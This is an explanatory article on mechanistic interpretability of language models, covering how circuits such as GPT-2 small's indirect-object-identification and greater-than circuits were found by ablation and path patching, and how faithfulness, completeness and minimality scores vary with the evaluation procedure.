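# Why language-model circuits are rarely reverse-engineered in full, and how individual circuits are validated

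## What is a circuit, and what would it mean to reverse-engineer one completely?

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Its developers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules the trained model uses to make its predictions. Those rules are implicit in the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover the rules from the weights, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

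A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, researchers claim, carries out one behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. Researchers have explained a number of circuits in language models, but nobody has a complete account of the program that a large model runs. Even accounts of single behaviours tend to have gaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic analysis. How serious the gaps are depends on what "complete" means, and people use the word in quite different ways.

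### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. The vector that comes out at the end is therefore a plain sum:

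final vector = token embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + …

Each layer contributes two terms, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads, several of which run side by side in a layer, move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head's weights split into two parts that can be studied separately. One part determines which earlier positions the head draws on, and the other determines what it copies from them and how it writes the result. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and writes the result back to the stream.

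At the last position, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The sum makes circuit research practical because it lets a researcher ask how much a single head added to the score of a single word. These contributions are not strictly independent, however, because the model rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. Most write-ups of the mathematics leave out this rescaling.

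### What counts as a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information between them. One of the simplest circuits has two nodes. For example, in the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the surname is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A head in an early layer copies to each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "urs" contains the information that "D" preceded it. When the model reaches the second "D", a head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "urs" and raises the logit of "urs". Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a two-layer model and called the later head an induction head. They then gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of English could not help, and the induction heads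 still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

Researchers differ on what counts as a node. In *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the original usage, nodes were features, meaning directions in a network's activations that stand for a recognisable concept. Much of the later work on language models uses whole attention heads and MLP layers, which are coarser units. Circuits also vary in scope. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which researchers test on a dataset of similar prompts, from circuits for a single prompt. A single-prompt circuit describes how the model reached one answer and may not explain its answers to other prompts.

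### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers find and test circuits mostly by interfering with a running model. Two interventions come up again and again, and a pair of prompts that differ in a single name is enough to explain both:

- Prompt A: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Prompt B: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The right ending is "Mary" for prompt A and "John" for prompt B. The logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", shows which name the model rates as more likely. Suppose it is +4 on prompt A and −4 on prompt B, and a researcher suspects that one attention head contributes to it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

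| Run | Logit difference, Mary minus John (invented) |
|---|---|
| Prompt A, model untouched | +4 |
| Prompt B, model untouched | −4 |
| Prompt A, head ablated | +1 |
| Prompt B, with the head's output from prompt A | +2 |

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. Here, ablating the head removes three of the model's four points, so the head matters for this answer. The replacement, or reference value, can be zero, the head's average output over many prompts, or its output on some other prompt. Zero is the crudest choice because later layers may never have received a zero there in training, so the damage may come mostly from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

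Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In the last row of the table, the model reads prompt B, but this one head outputs what it had output on prompt A. This moves the answer from −4 to +2, six of the eight points that separate the two prompts. Patching can also go from B into A, which is the same as ablating the head with its output on prompt B as the reference value. That direction shows whether the model needed the head for its answer on A, while patching from A into B shows how far the head is sufficient to restore that answer.

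*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou et al., 2024) recommends measuring the logit difference rather than the score of the right answer alone. The subtraction cancels out any head that raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally, since such a head does not help choose between them. The choice of prompts has a similar effect. Prompts A and B share their grammar, their setting and the fact that a name should come next, so patching between them misses the components that handle these features and finds those that respond to the giver's identity. A different pair of prompts would test a different distinction and might well point to different heads.

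The table also doesn't show what the head does. It would be the same whether the head copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence, marks "John" as a name that has already occurred twice, or passes along a signal from another head.

### Five rungs

That gap, between knowing that a component matters and knowing what it does, is the lowest of several. Claims about circuits fall roughly on a ladder, and each rung needs evidence that the one below does not supply:

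1. *These components matter.* Ablating or patching them changes the answer. Researchers call this localisation.
2. *Each component does this job.* One head detects that "John" occurs twice, another copies a name to the end of the sentence.
3. *The jobs combine into this algorithm.* Find the names, rule out the one that repeats, output the one that is left.
4. *The algorithm accounts for the behaviour on all relevant inputs.* It holds for other word orders, for three names, for names that the model splits into several tokens.
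5. *The whole model has a description of this kind*, for every behaviour and every component.

Patching can settle the first rung for a given set of prompts. For the second, a researcher must predict how the component will respond to untested inputs, and for the third, predict how the model's answer will change when an intermediate result is edited. For example, if a head signals which name is repeated, changing its signal to mark "Mary" should make the model answer "John". The fourth rung requires a thorough search for counterexamples, and the fifth requires a proof that nothing is left unexplained.

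*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar six-level scale for claims about features. The first level is that some decoder can extract a feature from the activations, and the last is that an explanation predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. The paper treats the levels as kinds of evidence rather than a strict logical chain. The same caution applies to claims about circuits, since there can be good evidence for an overall algorithm while the role of one head in it remains unclear.

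In practice, researchers build up an explanation through repeated decomposition, description and validation. They choose the units to divide the network into, propose what each unit does, and test the proposal. A failed test may mean that the description was wrong or that the units were. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so no single description fits it. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret. If two neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them covers 25 possible relations.

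### Where the aim came from

The goal of reverse-engineering a network completely comes from research on vision. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, argued that one could read algorithms directly off the weights of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves. The weights from an earlier curve detector to a later one trace the shape of the curve, positive along the arc and negative or near zero around it. In a talk that year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah defined reverse engineering as correctly understanding all the neurons, then understanding the weights that connect them. The team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well at the time, and Olah challenged the field to "fully understand" just one network. The group also rebuilt the curve detectors by hand,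 using a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes this work in detail. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), from the same series, compared a network's weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, extended the project to language models, starting with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, the large model of the day, had 96 layers and MLPs throughout.

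### How far "end-to-end" reaches

Papers on circuits often describe their results as "end-to-end", meaning that the explanation runs from the input tokens to the logits without gaps. The term implies little about the range of behaviour or inputs explained. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) presented what was, to their knowledge, the largest "end-to-end attempt" at a natural behaviour, and it covered only the Mary-and-John task, on sentences from 15 templates. Calling a circuit end-to-end in this sense means claiming the first three rungs, plus the fourth for sentences much like the ones in the experiment.

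Stronger wording is also common, and it does not always indicate weak work. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examines a paper that reported "fully reverse-engineering" a learned algorithm based on ablations and an analysis of the weights. This evidence supports less than the phrase suggests, a mismatch that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes to linguistic habit. Several groups have since replicated the findings, however, and the task was a narrow mathematical one, where strong conclusions are easier to reach.

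Most published circuits stop at the second or third rung, partly because of how the field judges them. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit counts as a success if it recovers the model's performance on the dataset that defines the capability. A team that meets this standard has no pressing need to test sentences outside the dataset. Testing them would also take a lot of work, because nobody can list all the relevant inputs for a behaviour in ordinary language. Olah and colleagues had seven separate lines of evidence for the curve detectors and still could not rule out that some other, rare pattern also activates them.

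Another reason is that an experiment may correctly identify one route by which a model arrives at an answer but miss others that contribute to it. Finding one route does not reveal how many there are. The missed routes could easily run through the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding these layers than in understanding attention. They thought that studying attention alone would explain less than the remaining third of a model, because many attention heads interact with MLPs. Most methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of only a single token, while much of what people want to understand in a model, such as a long chain of reasoning, spans thousands of tokens.

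Even when a model is simple enough to reach the fifth rung, its full description can be too large to hold in mind. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mathematics of a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, and found that it amounts to a set of lookup tables. Some entries record which token tends to follow which, and others record patterns with a gap, such as "keep … in mind". The tables also predict some of the model's mistakes. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay". The tables fully explain the model's algorithm, and the meaning of every entry is known. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has around 2.5 billion entries, and each head has two tables. The paper compares understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database.

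## How is a circuit found by hand, and where does the work go?

The circuit for the Mary-and-John task is the founding example of a natural behaviour traced by hand through a language model. Wang and colleagues, a team of five at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found it in 2022 in GPT-2 small. OpenAI had released that model in 2019, and with 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, it was already small and old by 2022. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thought the circuit was perhaps the third to be well understood in a real model.

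### Choosing the behaviour and writing the prompts

The team called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave". They chose it because it is a real feature of language that a simple algorithm can handle. GPT-2 small also does it well. Over 100,000 test sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

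The task is also convenient because the answer is a single token, there is one natural wrong answer to compare it with, and the model needs only one pass to produce it. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) recommends looking for tasks of this kind, and adds that smaller, simpler ones are likely to give results that are easier to interpret. The advice is sensible, but it means researchers pick behaviours partly because they expect to be able to explain them, so published circuits probably make language models look more orderly than they are.

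The team made the sentences by filling 15 templates with words from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words. In most templates, two people are in a place and one gives the other an object. Every word on the lists is one token long, so that each token position has the same role in every sentence from a template.

They also needed counterfactual sentences that remove the information the task depends on and keep everything else. They used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Claire gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer. They took patched values from these sentences and averaged over them for ablation. Averages over the ordinary sentences would have been a poor reference because a name repeats in every one, so the average output of a head that detects repetition would still carry the information that a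 name had repeated.

### Path patching

Activation patching changes a head's output for everything that comes after it. If the answer moves, the head may have acted on the logits directly, or it may have changed the behaviour of some later head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these cases apart. It changes what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver, and leaves the sender's other routes alone. It takes four runs of the model:

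1. Run the original sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run the counterfactual sentence and save every head's output.
3. Run the original again with all heads frozen at their saved values, except the sender, which gets its output from the counterfactual. Record what the receiver would take in.
4. Run the original once more with the receiver's input set to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.

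The change in the logit difference on the last run measures how much that path matters. The team averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The receiver can be the end of the residual stream, which gives a head's direct effect on the logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, attends where the two match, and copies a value from there.

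The third run freezes the heads but not the MLPs. A "direct" path from one head to another can therefore pass through several MLP layers, and the method counts whatever those layers compute as part of the connection between the heads.

### Working back from the answer

The search began at the logits. Of the 144 heads, three had a large positive direct effect: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer, counting from zero. Patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference, so they normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

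To find out what these heads do, Wang and colleagues looked at where they attend. The three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the team took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the weights a head uses for copying, and checked whether the same name was among the top five output tokens. It was in over 95% of samples for each of the three heads, compared with under 20% for an average head. The team called these three the name mover heads. The two opposing heads passed the same test with the sign reversed, so the team called them the negative name mover heads.

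The team then had to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". The values seemed settled, since these heads simply copy. The keys at "Mary" could hold little about the task, because the model processes that word before it reaches the second "John". The team therefore turned to the queries at the end of the sentence and used path patching to find four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect them. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The team called them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject.

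The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John". They might pass on the name itself, or the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, the team built six sets of sentences in which each signal was either intact or reversed, or in the case of the name, replaced with an unrelated one. They then patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each set. A simple sum fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

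logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing both signals made the model's output favor "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary" before.

Another round of path patching, into the values of the S-inhibition heads, led to two pairs of earlier heads. One pair attends from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to "went", the word after the first "John". A further round found the previous-token heads that the induction heads rely on. In this circuit, the induction heads' output marks that "John" has occurred before, and where, which is not their usual role. The team did not investigate how that works.

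The circuit now seemed to explain the path from the input to the answer. To check for missed heads that do the same job, the team ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. The team repeated the first search with the name movers ablated and added eight of these backup name mover heads to the circuit. Their existence also complicates any test based on ablation.

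### The finished circuit

The final version has 26 heads in seven classes. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work as follows:

| Class | Heads | Role in this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy to "went" the information that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark its position |
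| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and add to the same signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final "to" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Replace the name movers if those are ablated |

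Together the heads carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names, remove any that repeat, and output the one that remains. Repeating "Mary" as well should therefore cause errors, because repetition would no longer single out "John". When the team inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding an extra "John" in the same place did not increase errors.

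The result supports the account but also shows a case it does not cover. When both names repeat, the algorithm removes both and has nothing left to output, yet the model still prefers "Mary" about 77% of the time. A forum post, *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t*, makes this point. Wang and colleagues also wrote that they did not fully understand what happens in these sentences.

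### Where the judgement comes in

A program can run path patching over all 144 heads, but deciding what to patch and what the results mean is hard. At each stage the team had to choose which of a head's inputs to follow, propose a function that fits its attention pattern, and design an experiment that could disprove that proposal. For instance, they based the six sets of sentences for the S-inhibition heads on a guess about what information those heads might be passing on.

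Even the list of heads depends on the team's choices. The team counted a head as a backup if its effect exceeded 2% and it did not belong to another class, a cut-off they described as arbitrary. Of the eight heads that met it, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly follow "John". Three of the duplicate-token and induction heads have blurred attention patterns, and the team labelled them "fuzzy". The abstract on the conference website gives the total as 28 heads, not 26.

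The team also had to decide when to stop. They skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads "due to time constraints", and did not study the MLPs in detail. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together destroyed the behaviour, so the MLPs do something essential that the circuit diagram doesn't show.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that software has made locating circuits more efficient, but that explaining what the components do "remains largely manual".

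### A circuit that runs through the MLPs

Hanna and colleagues had to analyse MLPs to explain the greater-than behaviour in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. They measured performance as the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. For the counterfactual, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes almost any ending valid.

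The team had to choose the start years in its prompts carefully. GPT-2 usually splits a year such as 1732 into "17" and "32", but it treats 1700 as a single token, so "17" followed by "00" never occurs in ordinary tokenized text. The team therefore dropped every single-token year. It also dropped the first and last remaining start years of each century, so that each prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer.

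Path patching back from the logits showed that seven attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it to make later years more likely. When everything outside the circuit received the 01 prompts, the model kept 89.5% of its original score.

Hanna and colleagues say they have no conclusive answer for how the MLPs do this. They looked closely at the MLP in layer 10 and found that none of its 3,072 neurons computes greater-than alone, but the contributions of the ten most important ones add up to a rough version of it. They also found that the model's internal vectors for the start years lie in order along a curve. Ablating the dimensions that contain the curve hardly changed performance, even though the curve looks like the structure a comparison would need.

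### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied only one part of how it answers multiple-choice questions, which is how it produces the letter A, B, C or D once it has identified the right answer. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so the team could not study the behaviour in it instead.

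Finding the last components in the circuit was quite easy because the final vector is a sum, so the team could calculate each component's direct contribution to the logits without a separate run. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 from one question into another carried over most of the model's performance.

Explaining the heads was harder. The team sorted them into four groups and warned that the boundaries were not sharp. The most interesting group, the "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. The team could compress the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without loss, and guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should work as well with other labels. With random letters in place of A to D, they recovered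 only a third to a half of the lost performance, so the guess was partly right at best.

The researchers could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched individually. They traced some of the heads and MLPs that feed the correct letter heads, but described the rest of the circuit as "still undiscovered". They also tried to write the heads' behaviour as a short program, but found that any version simple enough to reason about left out details that probably matter on unusual inputs.

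Chinchilla has about 35 times as many heads as GPT-2 small, and the search still worked at that scale. But the explanation covered less of the route from input to output than the one for the Mary-and-John task. Because Chinchilla is so much larger, the team also had to extensively redesign the software they had written for small models.

### What later work revised

The biggest change to the original account of the Mary-and-John circuit concerns the negative name movers, heads that lower the right answer's logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier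 occurrence and lowers the word's logit.

Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 suppresses that prediction, which makes "war" more likely. This suppression improves the model's predictions on most text. In the Mary-and-John task, the name movers predict the correct name, but the head still suppresses it. The original description of the head's behaviour was accurate for the sentences studied, but those sentences gave a misleading picture of its function.

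McDougall and colleagues also had good evidence from the weights. For about 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. They believed this was the most comprehensive account yet of any component in a language model, but it leaves out exactly when the head suppresses a word and by how much.

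Copy suppression also changes the explanation of the backup heads. When the name movers are ablated, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. This is part of why the logit difference recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to the two negative heads, and most of the rest to heads that work by a different mechanism.

Most of the original results are also averages over thousands of sentences, which can hide failures on particular names. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI*, a forum post from 2024, reports results for all nine million sentences that fit one ordering of the names in the templates. The model fails for a noticeable share of the names, including "Lisa", despite an average logit difference of 3.56.

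### How long it takes, and what carries over

No one seems to have published how many hours or months any of these circuits took. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the closest is a remark that one author spent an hour thinking before finding the sentences that make the model fail. Lieberum and colleagues call the manual work "very labor intensive" and note that Lieberum did most of the experiments. Hanna and colleagues report that their final experiments need less than 24 hours on a single graphics processor, but this counts only machine time and leaves out the experiments that led nowhere.

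Some of the work on one circuit helps with the next. Hanna and colleagues could use path patching because the Redwood team had already developed it, and the Redwood team recognised induction heads because Elhage and colleagues had described them. The findings transfer less well. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, complains that the effort put into one circuit "does nothing for the next". Khadka is referring to automated searches, which start afresh for each behaviour, but someone working by hand also has to write new prompts, run a new search and come up with new hypotheses.

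The greater-than circuit works better on some kinds of prompts than others. On prompts about an event that started in one year and ended in another, it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance. On a plain list of rising years it recovered 67.8%, and adding another MLP and two heads raised that to 90.3%. When the prompt called for a smaller number or an exact one, GPT-2 small sometimes used a completely different set of components, and sometimes used the greater-than circuit and got the answer wrong.

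A different model may need a new analysis even for the same behaviour. Rai and colleagues point out that if circuits are not universal, researchers will have to put substantial independent effort into each task in each model. The Redwood team did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. As in GPT-2 small, only a small set of heads directly affected the answer, but some of them attended to neither name.

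Partly for this reason, researchers keep studying behaviours they already understand. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the Mary-and-John task in part because its results can be compared with published findings. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests a newer method on the greater-than task because its circuit is well characterised.

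## How do researchers test whether they have found the right components?

The list of 26 heads in GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit is a hypothesis. It might omit heads that the model relies on, or include heads that do nothing useful. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria to catch such mistakes: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. These criteria test only the list of components. Other tests, such as causal scrubbing, check whether each head does the job its name suggests.

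### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit on its own, the team gave GPT-2 small an ordinary sentence and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at token positions where those heads have no role. The MLPs ran as usual. If F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit run this way, and F(M) that of the full model, then faithfulness depends on the gap between them:

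|F(M) − F(C)|

The model's average was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone scored 3.10, or 87% of the full model's score.

A circuit can do well here and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer, either of which is enough. A circuit that contains only one of them would be perfectly faithful. The completeness criterion deals with this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the model. For every subset K of the circuit, the following difference should be small, where ∖ means "without":

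|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

If K is the whole first route, removing it leaves the circuit with no components, but the model still answers correctly through the second route.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. The team then built subsets one head at a time, choosing heads that increased the difference, and found differences of up to 3.09. This is 87% of the model's full score, which matches the faithfulness figure only by coincidence. One of these subsets contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The large differences show that the circuit is incomplete, but the team could not interpret such mixtures and so does not know what is missing.

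Minimality guards against the opposite mistake, a list that is too long. For each component v, there must be some set K of other components such that removing v as well makes a noticeable difference:

|F(C ∖ (K and v)) − F(C ∖ K)|

The criterion has to allow for K because of redundancy. A backup head does little until the heads it backs up are gone. The published values give these scores for five of the heads:

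| Head (v) | Removed first (K) | Before removing v | After | Score | Share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, duplicate-token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 37% |
| 10.7, negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 0.94 | 26% |
| 9.9, name mover | nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 9.6, name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 9.0, backup name mover | name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1% |

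All 26 heads reach at least 1%, which the team counted as a pass. This standard is lenient because the researchers can pick the K that gives each head its highest score. The score also doesn't reflect the direction of the change. Head 9.6 passes even though, in the test chosen for it, removing it made the circuit slightly better at the task. The third row gives a starting value of 2.62 for the intact circuit, but the main text implies 3.10. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the lower value would put faithfulness at 74%.

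The team also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it would have ranked above the circuit they published. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, though the more intensive search found large gaps in both circuits.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

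Faithfulness is a test of sufficiency: keep only the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. A test of necessity removes only the circuit and leaves everything else running. Barez and colleagues express both as fractions of the full model's score:

sufficiency = (score with everything outside the circuit ablated) ÷ (score of the full model)

necessity = 1 − (score with only the circuit ablated) ÷ (score of the full model)

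Sufficiency and necessity can give opposite results for the same component. The three name movers have the largest positive direct effect on the answer, yet their necessity is only 0.05 because the backup heads compensate for their removal. Conversely, the model prefers "John" to "Mary" without the first MLP, but nobody would expect that MLP to do the task alone. Sufficiency also depends on which other components the researcher leaves running. The 87% score for the Mary-and-John circuit comes from running 26 heads plus every MLP in the model.

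Recent papers usually subtract a floor first, because a model with everything ablated may still have a score above or below zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this version, in which m is the score and ∅ is the model with all its components ablated:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

The paper also computes this fraction with the circuit itself ablated and calls the result completeness. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This measure tests whether the circuit is necessary, whereas Wang and colleagues used "completeness" for a comparison of matching subsets.

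These fractions look like percentages but can go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give the example of a multiple-choice question on which the full model scored −0.04, meaning that it slightly disfavoured the right option. It scored −0.16 on an altered version of the question, which served as the floor, and the circuit scored 0.10. The fraction came to 2.15. They propose a replacement that penalises overshooting as much as undershooting:

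1 − |L(M) − L(C)| ÷ |L(M) − L(M′)|, or 0 if this is negative

Here L(M′) is the model's score on the altered question. The circuit in the example gets 0. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, instead reports negative fractions unchanged, because the sign shows that an intervention pushed the model below the floor. The bounded score suits averages over single questions, where one extreme value can dominate the result. But it gives 0 both to a circuit that does nothing and to one that does the opposite of the model.

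### How far the score moves

In 2024 it became clear how much a faithfulness score owes to the procedure behind it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then rescored the Mary-and-John circuit in several ways, without changing the circuit:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
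|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads, not whole heads | Much higher |
| Take replacement values from single prompts, not averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the giver first | Higher than with the other order |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

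The published 87% rose above 100% or fell below 0%, depending on the combination. The version that best matched the original claim, with specific connections at specific positions, gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.

An invented example shows why the last row matters. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. But scoring each sentence separately gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The real scores vary far more, and a few sentences score in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences.

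Some of these choices have a right answer. If a circuit consists of particular connections, researchers should test it by ablating connections. The reference value is harder to choose, because different values remove different information. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so that researchers know the true circuit in advance. One compiled model calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. The only information the model uses from one of its connections is the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection therefore seems unnecessary when researchers replace its value with one from another input, because the positions stay the same, but essential when they replace it with zero, because that removes the positions.

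Earlier researchers had treated the zero-based circuit as correct and used it to grade three automated search methods that relied on values from other inputs. All three methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit that matched the methods' own reference value, all three found it perfectly.

On this view, the reference value is part of the definition of the task, so the Mary-and-John circuit depends on which behavior researchers choose to explain. Zeros are appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages over similar sentences if it should cover only the choice between names.

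The reference value can also change which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made variants of published circuits by swapping some components for others and keeping the size fixed. They compared the variants in pairs, using two measures. The first was how close a circuit's output probabilities came to the full model's on 100 prompts. The second, on 100 different prompts, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for greater-than, a year later than the starting one. The first measure picked the circuit that did worse on the second in this share of pairs:

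| Reference value in the first measure | Mary-and-John | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Values from other prompts | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Mean | 24.7% | 6.2% |
| Zero | 19.5% | 53.4% |

With zeros as the replacement values, the faithfulness score for the greater-than task was no better than chance at identifying the better circuit. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often than the alternatives. The figures in the first row look somewhat better than they should, because the second measure also used values from other prompts.

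The choice between ablating whole components and ablating connections can matter even more. A test on whole components keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including many that the circuit leaves out. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits' accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when all the outgoing connections were kept than when only the selected ones were. Miller and colleagues had found a difference in the opposite direction for the Mary-and-John circuit, so readers can't correct for the choice by adjusting all scores in the same direction.

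The metric can also hide failures. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) puts the Mary-and-John circuit's faithfulness at 0.956, using the average logit difference and mean ablation. But the circuit reproduces only 15.2% of the cases in which GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. It answers correctly where the model does, but often also where the model doesn't, which makes it a flawed explanation of the model.

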